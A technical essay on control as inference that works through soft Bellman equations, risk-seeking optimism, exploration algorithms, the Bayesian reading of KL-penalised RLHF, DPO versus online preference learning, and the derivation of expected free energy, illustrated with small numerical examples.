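A probability can't exceed 1, so no reward can be positive. If the rewards have an upper limit, we can subtract it from all of them, which is harmless if all plans have the same length.

Now suppose that O is "yes" at every step. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a whole trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) is

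p(trajectory | success) ∝ p(trajectory) · exp( total reward )

Given success, a trajectory is probable if it was already likely and collects a lot of reward. Making the probability of success at each step exponential in the reward is convenient because multiplying these probabilities adds the rewards in the exponent.

To act, the agent only needs the probability of its next action, which it can find by working backwards from the last step. Let Q(s, a) be the log of the probability that every remaining step succeeds if the agent does a in s, and let V(s) be the same quantity before it has picked an action. Then

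V(s) = ln Σ p(a | s) exp( Q(s, a) )

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ln E[ exp( V(s′) ) ]

The first line averages over actions using the prior p(a | s), and the second averages over next states. Bayes' rule then gives the policy as the prior times the likelihood of success, divided by the overall probability of success:

π(a | s) = p(a | s) · exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

This is the softmax policy, the exponential choice rule from the earlier sections with Q in place of the immediate reward.

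If the dynamics are deterministic, so that each action leads to one known state, the average over next states disappears:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

This is the soft Bellman equation, which has the same form as the ordinary Bellman equation except that V(s) is a "soft" maximum of the Q values. In this case the equivalence with entropy-regularised control is exact. The policy that maximises expected reward plus entropy perfectly reproduces the distribution of successful trajectories.

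The prior over actions can matter even here. The earlier agent had three doors, two of which led to A. With an even prior over the doors, it got A 89% of the time. If its prior gives the two doors to A a combined probability of one half, the figure returns to 80%. Levine notes that we can move any uneven prior into the reward, which here means subtracting ln 2 from the reward for each door to A.

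### The gamble

The average over next states returns when outcomes are random. Suppose a safe action pays 1, and a risky one pays 3 or −3 with equal chance. The risky action is worth 0 on average, so an agent that maximises expected reward plays safe. An agent with a uniform prior that conditions on success gives the two actions these weights:

safe: exp(1) = 2.72

risky: ½ exp(3) + ½ exp(−3) = 10.07

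The agent takes the risky action 79% of the time. When it takes that action and assumes success, it assigns a 99.8% probability to having won the toss. Levine calls such an agent optimistic, because one very good outcome can dominate the average even when bad outcomes are just as likely.

Making the agent more sensitive to reward doesn't help. If all the payoffs double, it gambles 96% of the time. As rewards grow, an agent of this kind approaches the ordinary reward maximiser only if the outcomes of its actions are certain.

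The agent reasons correctly about the event it conditions on. After we subtract 3 from every payoff to keep the probabilities from exceeding 1, the safe action "succeeds" with probability exp(−2), or about 14%, and the risky one with probability 50%, so the gamble would be the better choice if success in this sense were the goal.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyses tasks in which success is a real event, such as reaching a goal. The method records many attempts, keeps the successful ones and imitates their actions. Russo proves that exact conditioning of this kind never lowers the success rate. In a one-step task, the proportional gain equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their mean. If two actions are chosen equally often and succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, conditioning raises the overall rate only from 50% to 50.005%.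 In tasks with several steps, successful attempts also contain lucky events, and Russo points out that the new policy "cannot re-create the luck".

In our gamble, an agent that starts by choosing at random raises its rate of "success" from 32% to 42% by conditioning on it, but its expected reward falls from 0.5 to 0.21. Russo's guarantee still holds, because it covers the rate of "success" rather than the expected reward we want to increase.

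The exponential link between reward and success is therefore a modelling choice that can change which action is preferred. When rewards are normally distributed, this link scores each option by its mean reward plus half the variance, which favours noisier options. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026), which models exploration when rewards are noisy and change over time, uses a logistic link instead and reports that an exponential version of its model fails. The table applies three links to the gamble.

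| Probability of success for reward r | Safe action | Risky action | How often the agent gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, exp(r − 3) | 0.14 | 0.50 | 79% |
| Logistic, 1 / (1 + exp(−r)) | 0.73 | 0.50 | 41% |
| Straight line, (r + 3) / 6 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 43% |

The probability of success always ranks single actions by their expected reward only if it increases linearly with reward. But over several steps, multiplying linear probabilities doesn't add up the rewards, as multiplying exponential ones does.

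### Holding the transition probabilities fixed

Levine explains the optimism by saying that the agent behaves as if it could influence chance events, subject to a penalty. In the gamble, it acts as if it could load the coin to win 99.8% of the time, which would raise the expected payoff to 2.99. The penalty is the KL divergence of the loaded coin from the fair one, 0.68. Subtracting it leaves 2.31, the log of the weight of 10.07. Exact conditioning gives the right answer for the controllers in Todorov's duality, which really can change the transition probabilities subject to this penalty, but not for a gambler with a fair coin.

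Levine's remedy is to forbid this influence. The agent looks for the policy whose trajectories come closest to the successful ones, but it must use the true transition probabilities when it works out those trajectories. The backward step becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V(s′) ]

The risky action is now worth 0, so its weight is exp(0) = 1, and the agent gambles 1 / (1 + 2.72) = 27% of the time. When the transition probabilities are held fixed, the policy again maximises expected reward plus entropy, whether or not outcomes are random.

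Levine shows that this is a case of structured variational inference, which approximates a distribution with the closest member of a restricted family. Usually the restriction is there only to make the calculation feasible, and a closer approximation is better. In the gamble, however, the best permitted policy still has a divergence of 1.24 from the distribution of successful trajectories, and closing that gap would mean loading the coin again. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the optimism as an artifact of exact inference, but one can't tell that from the probability model alone. Levine holds the transitions fixed because he knows agents can't control them, and he admits that this departure from ordinary inference is "perhaps a bit unsatisfying".

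*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) avoids the problem by treating the whole policy as the unknown to be inferred. It uses no optimality variables and keeps the expected sum of rewards as the objective. The agent's choices still vary, but only because it is uncertain which deterministic policy is best.

The two versions of control as inference make different predictions, which an experimenter can test without knowing the agent's rewards or temperature. The experimenter offers the agent bread for certain, a cracker for certain, or a ticket with an even chance of either, and assumes that its prior over the three is even. If the agent takes the bread nine times as often as the cracker, the two versions predict different rates for the ticket. An agent that conditions on success exactly gives the ticket the average of the other two weights, so it takes the ticket five times as often as the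 cracker. An agent that holds the transitions fixed averages the rewards before exponentiation, so it takes the ticket √9, or three, times as often as the cracker. Doubling the payoffs in the gamble also separates the versions, because the first agent then gambles more often, 96% of the time, and the second less often, 12% of the time.

### Planning as a separate kind of inference

"Planning as inference" can refer to several different calculations. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) compares them by writing each as an optimisation with the same reward and transition terms but different entropy terms. Marginal inference, the exact conditioning described above, averages over everything unknown, including the agent's own later actions. MAP inference finds the single most probable trajectory, including any lucky events in it. Marginal MAP averages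 over events but fixes one sequence of actions in advance, so the actions can't depend on what happens, as with the agent that never considered looking at the lamp before pressing a button.

None of these is the same as finding the best policy when outcomes are random. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show that planning has its own entropy term, which includes the entropy of the next state given the current state and action but not the entropy of the actions. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) express the same correction as a penalty on action entropy added to variational free energy. Active inference needs further entropy terms, which reward gaining information.

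An example without any randomness shows what the correction does. One door leads to a cracker worth 0.6. Another leads to a room with ten buttons, and the agent knows which one delivers bread worth 1. The other nine deliver nothing. Marginal inference with a uniform prior values the room at

ln( (exp(1) + 9) / 10 ) = 0.16

because it averages over all the buttons the agent might press. The agent therefore picks the room only 39% of the time. With the correction, the room is worth 1, since the agent will press the right button, and it always goes in.

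The correction doesn't by itself remove the optimism about chance. The quantity that Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues maximise is

(1/λ) ln E[ exp( λ · total reward ) ]

where λ is a risk parameter. With λ = 1, the gamble is worth 2.31 against 1 for the safe action, so the corrected agent gambles every time, compared with 79% before. It plays safe only when λ is below about 0.24. Expected reward returns as λ approaches zero, and Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues present λ as a way to choose how much risk the agent seeks. Nuijten and colleagues say that the correction penalises plans that rely on lucky outcomes. In the gamble, that is true only if λ is small or the coin's probabilities are also held fixed.

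In an ordinary MDP, the corrected inference reproduces value iteration, a standard algorithm that applies the Bellman equation repeatedly, so it predicts no new behaviour. It is useful because it leads to an algorithm for MDPs with too many states to list. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues developed this algorithm, value belief propagation, by adapting loopy belief propagation, which approximates probabilities in large models by passing messages between variables. They tested it on 5,000 small random MDPs where they could also compute exact answers. It chose better actions than every other type of inference, even those computed exactly, when outcomes were very random, but exact MAP and marginal MAP did better when outcomes were nearly certain. On six domains from a 2011 planning competition, it roughly matched the best method in each, and it clearly beat a strong marginal MAP planner in the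 two where outcomes were most random.

### What the agent doesn't know

So far the agent has known the odds and the payoffs, but a reinforcement learning agent usually has to discover them. Levine lists "a natural exploration strategy" among the attractions of control as inference, since an agent that values entropy keeps trying different actions. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) disputed this in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, arguing that the "posterior" over actions has no close relation to the probability that an action is best, given what the agent has seen. The usual algorithms put the agent's average estimate of each reward into the exponential, so an action that certainly gives a reward of 0 gets the same weight as one the agent thinks is equally likely to give 2 or −2.

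The simplest example has N actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with even odds, and the agent doesn't know which. The other actions all give slightly less than 1. By trying action 2 once, the agent learns which action is best.

A Bayes-optimal agent, which plans for what it might learn, tries action 2 first. If the reward is −2, the agent gets 3 less than action 1 would have given and never tries action 2 again. Its average regret is 1.5.

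Thompson sampling draws one possible world from the agent's beliefs in each episode and acts as if that world were real. In the good world, it waits one episode on average before trying action 2, which gives an average loss of 1. In the bad world, it eventually tries the action once and loses 3. The average loss across the two worlds is 2.

Soft Q-learning applies the soft Bellman equation to the agent's estimates, with the transitions held fixed. Action 2 has an estimated reward of 0, while the other N − 1 actions have rewards of about 1. With 100 actions, the agent tries action 2 about once in 270 episodes if β = 1 and about once in 14,600 if β = 5. Its best option is to set β near zero and choose almost at random until it tries action 2, but even then its regret grows in proportion to the number of actions.

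In the second test, DeepSea, the agent starts at the top left of an N-by-N grid and drops one row at each step, moving left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the only reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent has to go right every time to reach it. An agent that chooses at random would make 20 moves right in a row about once in a million episodes. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that the learning time of soft Q-learning rose steeply with the size of the grid, while Thompson sampling performed well on large grids. The pattern was the same when the agents used small neural networks instead of tables.

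On a wider set of benchmark tasks, soft Q-learning did markedly worse on those that required exploration. It also did worse on some basic tasks, which O'Donoghue and colleagues attribute to having tuned its temperature for DeepSea. They accept that algorithms from control as inference are easy to implement, work well with neural networks, and can perform extremely well where exploration isn't the bottleneck.

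*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) shows that on some tasks the regret of softmax control as inference grows in proportion to the number of episodes. This is unsurprising at a fixed temperature. The agent at the two labelled doors, for example, enters the hall 27% of the time even when it knows where the bread is, and each such visit adds to its regret. These visits can be justified by the agent's objective, which is to maximise reward plus entropy. The same objective doesn't justify the delay of the agent that takes 14,600 episodes to try action 2, because discovering an action with a reward of 2 would also have raised its reward plus entropy.

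### Putting uncertainty back in

O'Donoghue and colleagues proposed a repair based on K-learning, an algorithm that O'Donoghue had introduced in 2018. It takes the average of the exponential over the agent's uncertainty about each action's value. For action 2, the weight is

½ exp(2β) + ½ exp(−2β)

This has the same form as the weight of the risky action in the gamble. That weight made the agent bet on a coin that would be fair again on the next toss, whereas this one makes it try an action whose payoff never changes, so if the action turns out to pay well, the agent can use it forever. With β = 1, the weight of action 2 is 3.76, against 2.72 for action 1. O'Donoghue and colleagues calculate that the best β for the first episode is about 10, at which the agent tries action 2 with probability 0.94. Its regret is at most 2.2.

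In tasks with several steps, K-learning uses

K(s, a) = E[r] + β σ² / (2n) + E[ V(s′) ]

where n is the number of times the agent has done a in s and σ sets the size of the uncertainty. The middle term is a bonus that shrinks with experience. The last term uses the plain average over next states, so the agent is optimistic about what it hasn't learned but not about luck. β also follows a schedule instead of staying fixed. With these changes, the average regret has a bound that matches the best known one for Thompson sampling, apart from logarithmic factors, and in DeepSea the algorithm also coped well with large grids.

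Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, argue that the posterior should instead be the probability that the best policy would visit a given state and take a given action there. They illustrate this with a chain of L states. At each state the agent can leave with zero reward or take a small negative reward to continue, and the last state is worth 1 or −1 with equal probability.

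| How the agent chooses | Average number of episodes to reach the end |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 1 |
| VAPOR | 1 |
| Thompson sampling | 2 |
| Probability that the best policy would get here and take this action | 2 |
| Probability that this action is best in this state | At least proportional to 2 to the power L |
| Soft Q-learning | At least proportional to 2 to the power L |

The fifth agent in the table uses correct probabilities and still fails. At every state, continuing is the best action with probability 0.5, so the agent continues only half the time and rarely gets far. But walking three steps and then leaving is never the best plan, whatever the last state is worth. An agent that considered how it reached its current state would reason that being there makes sense only in the good world, and would continue to the end.

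The correct posterior is usually too expensive to compute. VAPOR approximates it by choosing visit probabilities λ(s, a), where λ no longer stands for a risk parameter, to maximise the sum of

λ(s, a) · { E[r(s, a)] + σ(s, a) √( −2 ln λ(s, a) ) }

over all steps, states and actions. The bonus is large where the agent is uncertain and seldom plans to go. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that VAPOR's average regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero. They also show that K-learning is nearly the same method with a single temperature for all states and actions, where VAPOR has a separate one for each.

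VAPOR learned DeepSea faster than Thompson sampling and K-learning did. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version for neural networks reached a standard agent's peak score in about half as many frames. It needed about two-thirds as many frames as the standard agent with a fixed entropy bonus.

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, kept the optimality variable and added a second invented variable, which is "yes" when the agent is uncertain. This leads to the reward

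(1 − P) · E[r] + P · U

where U is a measure of the agent's uncertainty about the action and P is the probability that the second variable is "yes". Ma and Lee choose P to be U divided by its maximum. An agent that knows nothing about an action therefore ignores its estimated reward and pursues only the uncertainty, and it gradually shifts to the reward as it learns. They prove that the regret is close to the lowest possible for any algorithm, given a suitable prior and a suitable scale for U.

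Both conditions matter. Ma and Lee construct a task with two actions in which a confident but wrong prior keeps the agent on the worse action indefinitely with high probability. The scale of U can also cause problems. Suppose U is one over the square root of the number of tries, capped at 1. After four tries of an action with an estimated reward of 0.8, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, so the agent would prefer a fully known action with a reward of 0.7. A larger scale for U prevents this.

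EUBRL also did well in experiments, though on a small standard task its lead over the next best method (3,473 points to 3,465) was within the margin of error. On DeepSea, Ma and Lee found that Thompson sampling scaled poorly, perhaps because it resampled too often, whereas O'Donoghue and colleagues had found that it scaled well. The ranking on this task evidently depends on how each algorithm is implemented as well as on the principle behind it.

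### Whether the repaired theory is the same theory

Part of Levine's equivalence holds without correction. If an agent knows its environment, and we fix the reward, the action prior and the temperature, then variational inference with fixed transitions gives the same policy as entropy-regularised control in every MDP. An agent using either method would still choose the same policy after any change to the environment that it knows about, which makes this a shared response. The equivalence also rules out some behaviour, as the test with the bread, the cracker and the ticket shows. But it doesn't determine how an agent should learn, because it is compatible with any method of estimating rewards.

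The repairs change the objective. Kandemir and Çelikok note that K-learning, VAPOR and EUBRL each add a term for uncertainty, and that no earlier study had proved comparable regret guarantees for control as inference without one. Framing control as inference doesn't determine this term. We can write any bonus b(s, a), even one that makes the agent explore badly, as part of an inference problem by setting the probability of success proportional to exp(r + b). The guarantees depend on how large the bonus is and how it shrinks with experience.

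VAPOR has the best claim to be inference in the ordinary sense, since it approximates the probability of a real event, namely that the best policy visits a given state and takes a given action there. Tarbouriech and colleagues also prove that this probability exactly equals the average visit frequency of an agent that uses Thompson sampling. This result is a substantive link between inference and control, but it concerns a different kind of agent from Levine's, because "best" here means earning the most reward and VAPOR does not use the variable with the exponential probability.

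An experimenter could tell the two kinds apart by giving them enough practice at the labelled doors. The agent with a fixed temperature of 1 would settle at opening the pantry door 73% of the time. In a one-step task like this, K-learning raises β without limit once the agent has nothing left to learn, so the agent would end up opening the pantry door every time.

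## Fine-tuning language models as Bayesian updating

A language model gives a probability to every possible reply to a prompt, so it is a policy whose actions add one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to imitate text, then adjust it towards replies that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the language model to earn more of the predicted reward. The algorithm also penalises the model for moving away from the reference model, a copy saved before this stage. For a given prompt, it maximises

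J(π) = E[ r(y) ] − τ D( π ‖ π_ref )

where y is a reply. The penalty weight τ is a temperature, the inverse of β in the earlier choice rule, though papers on language models usually call it β too. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best policy has the form of a Bayesian posterior:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/τ ) / Z

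The reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the likelihood, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove it, take the logarithm of this formula, solve for r and substitute the result into J:

J(π) = τ ln Z − τ D( π ‖ π* )

The divergence is the only term that depends on π, and it is zero only when π = π*. This is control as inference with the reference model as the prior over actions. Adding a token has a deterministic outcome, so the two versions of control as inference agree here.

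Suppose someone asks for a lunch idea, and τ = 1.

| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Soup | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Curry | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The fine-tuned policy scores 1.03 on J, compared with 0.70 for the reference model and 0.39 for a policy that always suggests curry. As with preference priors, adding a constant to every reward does not change any of the probabilities.

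As in the earlier examples of control as inference, the 0.53 is a probability given assumed success, not the model's degree of belief that curry is the best lunch.

### What the identity predicts

Researchers who study an animal must estimate its prior, reward and temperature from its behaviour, but an engineer fine-tuning a language model can read the prior off the reference model, compute the reward with the reward model and look up the temperature τ in the training settings. Nothing is left to fit, so the identity allows only one policy. If the model still suggests curry only 40% of the time after training, either the training stopped short of the optimum or the network can't represent it.

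The identity also predicts what happens when the engineer lowers the penalty:

| τ | Toast | Soup | Curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 32% | 35% |
| 1 | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 16% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.01% | 1% | 99% |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Korbak and colleagues call the last row distribution collapse. They cite signs of it in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation, such as repetitive and less fluent text. Better rewards wouldn't prevent it. Even if curry really is the best lunch, few people want a model that never suggests anything else. Any theory of reward maximisation predicts the last row without the Bayesian reading, but the identity also gives the rows in between.

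Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that calling this procedure reinforcement learning "is just a redescription". One can fold the penalty into the reward, but the new reward, r + τ ln(π_ref/π), depends on the policy being trained. They also note that maximising reward without the penalty leads to collapse, while comparable results come from a method that minimises a different divergence and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning. This is a good argument that the divergence matters. But J is the same function under either name, so the behaviour of a model trained on it can't be evidence for the Bayesian description over the other.

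Models in use may not have reached the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from the reference. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account doesn't explain why reward during training rises roughly with the square root of the divergence, as Yuntao Bai and others found in 2022. The posteriors in the lunch example do follow this pattern. As τ falls from 2 to 1, the gain in expected reward roughly doubles, from 0.33 to 0.65, while the divergence roughly quadruples, from 0.08 to 0.32. However, a model halfway through training at a fixed τ needn't match the posterior for any τ.

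*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the KL penalty only opposes a pressure that comes from expected reward, and so needs careful tuning. The paper instead divides each reward by the policy's current probability of the outcome, so that the model produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Without any penalty, the model would suggest soup a third of the time, curry two thirds of the time, and toast never. Adding a constant to every reward changes the behaviour of this method, but not that of KL-penalised training. For example, adding 1 would raise toast to one sixth.

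The identity also means that we don't have to train a model to match a posterior if we can sample from it. In the lunch example, we could draw replies from the reference model and keep every curry, 37% of the soups and 14% of the toasts. The replies we kept would have the fine-tuned proportions, without any change to the model's weights. Korbak and colleagues place such filtering in the same family as other sampling methods for Bayesian inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for black-box agents.

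### Training on preferences without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the posterior formula for the reward. For a prompt x,

r(x, y) = τ ln[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + τ ln Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible reply, which is hopeless for a language model. But the usual model of raters' choices, the Bradley–Terry model, depends only on differences in reward:

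P( y₁ preferred to y₂ ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) ) )

It predicts that raters prefer curry to soup 73% of the time and curry to toast 88% of the time. Both replies answer the same prompt, so τ ln Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = τ ln[ π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ] − τ ln[ π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ]

The right-hand side contains only probabilities that language models can compute. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) replaces π* with the model being trained and adjusts that model to maximise the probability the formula gives to the raters' actual choices. It needs no separate reward model and doesn't sample new replies during training.

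In the lunch example, the log ratios are 0.97 for curry, −0.03 for soup and −1.03 for toast. Each is 1.03 below the corresponding reward of 2, 1 or 0, so the log ratios recover only the differences between the rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this offset, which can differ from prompt to prompt, affects neither the raters' choices nor the best policy, so not knowing it does no harm.

Early results favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues had models summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries. DPO won 61% of the comparisons, against 57% for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for fine-tuning language models. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% and PPO 26%. When the models wrote film reviews, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model,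 even when PPO had access to the true reward. Both methods had the same objective, so PPO must have been worse at optimising it.

### When the two routes should agree

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO share an optimum when optimisation is exact and the reward model can express the same rewards as the policies' log probabilities. The proof is short if we replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. Fitting the reward model to the comparisons then selects the reward ln π for some policy π, and DPO would select the same π directly. Maximising ln π plus entropy returns π, by the construction we used earlier to relabel any policy as optimal. With a reference model, the proof also requires that the network can represent the best-fitting policies.

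The theorem holds for any set of comparisons, but both routes also need adequate coverage to find a good policy. If raters only compare toast with soup, DPO fixes the ratio of soup to toast, but the share of curry can be anywhere from 0% to nearly 100%. A reward model has to extrapolate a reward for curry, but if it gives toast 0, soup 1 and curry between 0 and 2, the KL penalty keeps the share of curry between 13% and 53%. This limit on curry's reward breaks the theorem's condition of matching classes, since DPO's implied reward has no such limit. Yuda Song and others proved in 2024 that offline methods like DPO, which train on a fixed set of comparisons, need better coverage than online methods, which sample from the model during training.

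### Why reinforcement learning still does better

In most later comparisons, online methods beat offline ones. Swamy and colleagues found this odd, because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the preference data it learned from, and sampling from the policy doesn't add any.

They tested it on the same kind of Reddit summaries, using small models from the Pythia family. To rule out differences between algorithms, they used DPO's loss for both routes. The offline model trained on human comparisons. For the online one, a reward model learned from the same comparisons, starting from the same copy of the language model. It then ranked 25 new summaries of each post, and the policy trained on the best and worst of them. GPT-4o judged the final summaries against human-written ones. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates, averaged over three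 training runs:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2% | not given |
| Online DPO, starting from the reference model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The fairest comparison is between offline DPO and online DPO from the reference model, where the gap is about 6 points at both sizes. The last row is harder to interpret because the experimenters used the offline DPO model as the new reference. By the posterior formula, a second update with the same reward counts the evidence twice, which is equivalent to halving τ. In the lunch example, this would raise the probability of curry from 53% to 80%. Swamy and colleagues found that the extra round also improved a score that included the KL penalty,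 so a looser penalty probably isn't the whole explanation.

They then tested several explanations on the same task. Nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the smaller model's win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%, although more online samples should help if they merely made optimisation easier. An online round still raised the win rate of offline DPO from 56.8% to 65.2% when all the comparisons came from one model's summaries, which counts against the explanation that reward models benefit more from varied data.

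They favour the explanation that judging a summary is easier than writing one, so a network might learn a good reward from fewer comparisons than it needs to learn a good policy. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all policies.

Learning a reward model and learning a policy are different problems even when each reward corresponds to exactly one policy. Suppose a model writes two-word requests and gets a reward of 1 if the second word is "please". The reference model starts with "Tea" or "Hurry" equally often, and adds "please" 90% of the time after "Tea" and 10% of the time after "Hurry". The reward model only has to learn to check the second word. With τ = 1, the best policy starts with "Tea" 68% of the time, so the model being trained also has to learn how its first word affects the chance that it writes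 "please" next. In a long summary, every token involves a calculation like this one.

Several results fit this explanation. Reward models with 1.4 billion parameters were about as good as ones with 6.9 billion at picking the best of a large model's summaries. On held-out human comparisons, an ordinary reward model gave the raters' choices a likelihood of 0.593, against 0.526 for the reward implied by DPO. If the explanation is right, the advantage should also disappear when writing is as easy as judging. With two-word summaries, an online round raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. GPT-4o labelled the comparisons both in this test and in the one where the gain was 8.4 points, so a change of judge doesn't explain the difference.

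Another test scored summaries by their word overlap with a human-written summary that the models couldn't see. The online round changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352. This is weaker evidence, because a reward model that can't predict the score can't improve the summaries much, however hard they are to write. The gap should also close with enough data, but Swamy and colleagues saw it stay roughly constant as they varied the amount.

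### Replies and later results

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) instead hypothesizes that offline methods apply the penalty inappropriately because they use replies that the current model didn't write. It reports experiments by Yunhao Tang and others in which both online and offline training eventually made models worse as they moved away from the reference, offline training more so. Swamy and colleagues accept that the penalty contributes, but cite studies in which adding a proper KL penalty to DPO didn't close the whole gap. They use the same penalty formula in both routes, but this doesn't settle whether the penalty explains the gap, since the formula can have different effects on different replies.

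Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop the assumption that the models can represent the right answer. With unlimited data and exact optimisation, they prove the following:

| What the networks can represent | Which route does better |
|---|---|
| Both the true reward and the best policy | Neither |
| The true reward but not the best policy | RLHF does at least as well |
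| The best policy but not the true reward | DPO does at least as well |
| Neither | Either can win; they tie if the classes match |

They reproduced the middle two rows with a 774-million-parameter model by freezing parts of the policy or the reward model. They also suggest that DPO beat PPO in 2023 because PPO had to rely on a weak reward model.

With limited data, RLHF can outperform DPO even if both networks are adequate. Shi and colleagues construct a task with d features, of which only k affect the reward. With n comparisons, the reward model's error shrinks like k ln(d)/n and DPO's like d/n, because the best policy depends on features that the reward ignores. If 10 features out of 1,000 matter, that is 69/n against 1,000/n, leaving out constants. The faster rate requires a computationally demanding search over sets of features. A method that needs less computation has a proven error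 bound that shrinks only with the square root of 1/n, so it has no guaranteed advantage on large datasets. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward models outperformed DPO's implied reward as data became scarcer.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can make a model worse even with unlimited, error-free data. In a lunch-menu version of the paper's example, the reference model suggests soup, curry and toast equally often, and training can change only one number, θ. The shares of soup, curry and toast are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so the model can't suggest more soup without suggesting less curry.

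If nearly all the comparisons are between soup and toast, DPO learns mainly that people prefer soup to toast. With τ = 1, it sets θ close to 1, which gives 67% soup, 9% curry and 24% toast, and the expected reward falls from 1 to 0.85. A reward model can learn all three rewards from the same data, because with unlimited data even the rare comparisons are plentiful. Reinforcement learning on that model then sets θ close to −1, which gives 66% curry and an expected reward of 1.42. Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds variables to the loss so that the implied reward can take values the policy alone couldn't express. It consistently beat DPO in their tests on language models.

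## Where the information-seeking term comes from, and its sign

In *Curious Inferences*, Seth and colleagues answer the dark-room objection by relying on a step from free energy to expected free energy, which rewards information gain. If that step is sound, curiosity follows from the free energy principle, and an active inference agent doesn't need the exploration bonuses that reinforcement learning researchers add to a reward by hand. Beren Millidge, a co-author of that reply, led another paper in the same year that challenged the derivation behind this step.

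Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, set out the usual argument roughly like this:

1. Everything that changes in an organism, including whatever determines its choice of actions, changes so as to lower free energy.
2. An agent chooses its actions according to its prior beliefs about what it will do.
3. An agent that expected to take actions with needlessly high free energy would take them, and so wouldn't be minimising free energy.
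4. The only consistent belief is therefore that it will minimise free energy into the future.
5. It doesn't yet know its future observations, so it has to average over the ones it predicts.

None of these steps supplies a formula for the free energy of a future observation. Active inference researchers generally used expected free energy, and so adopted its reward for information. Millidge and colleagues show that another formula has at least as good a claim to be the free energy of a future observation, and that it can penalize information gain.

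### The free energy of the future

For an observation that has already happened, we can split free energy into two parts:

F = −E[ ln p(o | s) ] + D( q(s) ‖ p(s) )

Here p(s) is the agent's belief before the observation, q(s) is its belief afterwards, and E averages over q(s). The first part measures how badly the new belief accounts for the observation. The second part, the complexity, measures how far the agent has changed its mind. Suppose the agent at the unlabelled doors smells bread and raises its belief in the left door from 0.5 to 0.8. The first part is then 0.50 and the complexity is 0.19, which add up to the surprise of 0.69. Changing its mind adds 0.19 to the total, but this is more than offset because the new belief fits the smell better. The same 0.19 is the information gain from the sniff, which counts as a benefit in expected free energy.

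To extend free energy to the future, we need a preferred model, C(o, s), which gives the joint probability of observations and states in the world the agent wants. Millidge and colleagues keep the terms of ordinary free energy, make them depend on the action a, and average over the predicted observations and states. They call the result the free energy of the future:

FEF(a) = E[ ln q(s | o) − ln C(o, s) ]

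Expected free energy looks almost the same:

G(a) = E[ ln q(s | a) − ln C(o, s) ]

The free energy of the future contains q(s | o), the belief the agent would hold after seeing o. Expected free energy contains q(s | a), the belief it holds before looking. Subtracting one from the other gives

FEF(a) − G(a) = E[ ln q(s | o) − ln q(s | a) ]

The right-hand side is the information gain, so expected free energy is the free energy of the future minus the information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information-seeking term is there "by construction".

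They prefer their own extension partly because it keeps the property that makes free energy useful in perception, which is that it can't be smaller than the surprise. If the preferred model keeps the correct posterior for each observation, then

FEF(a) = −E[ ln C(o) ] + error

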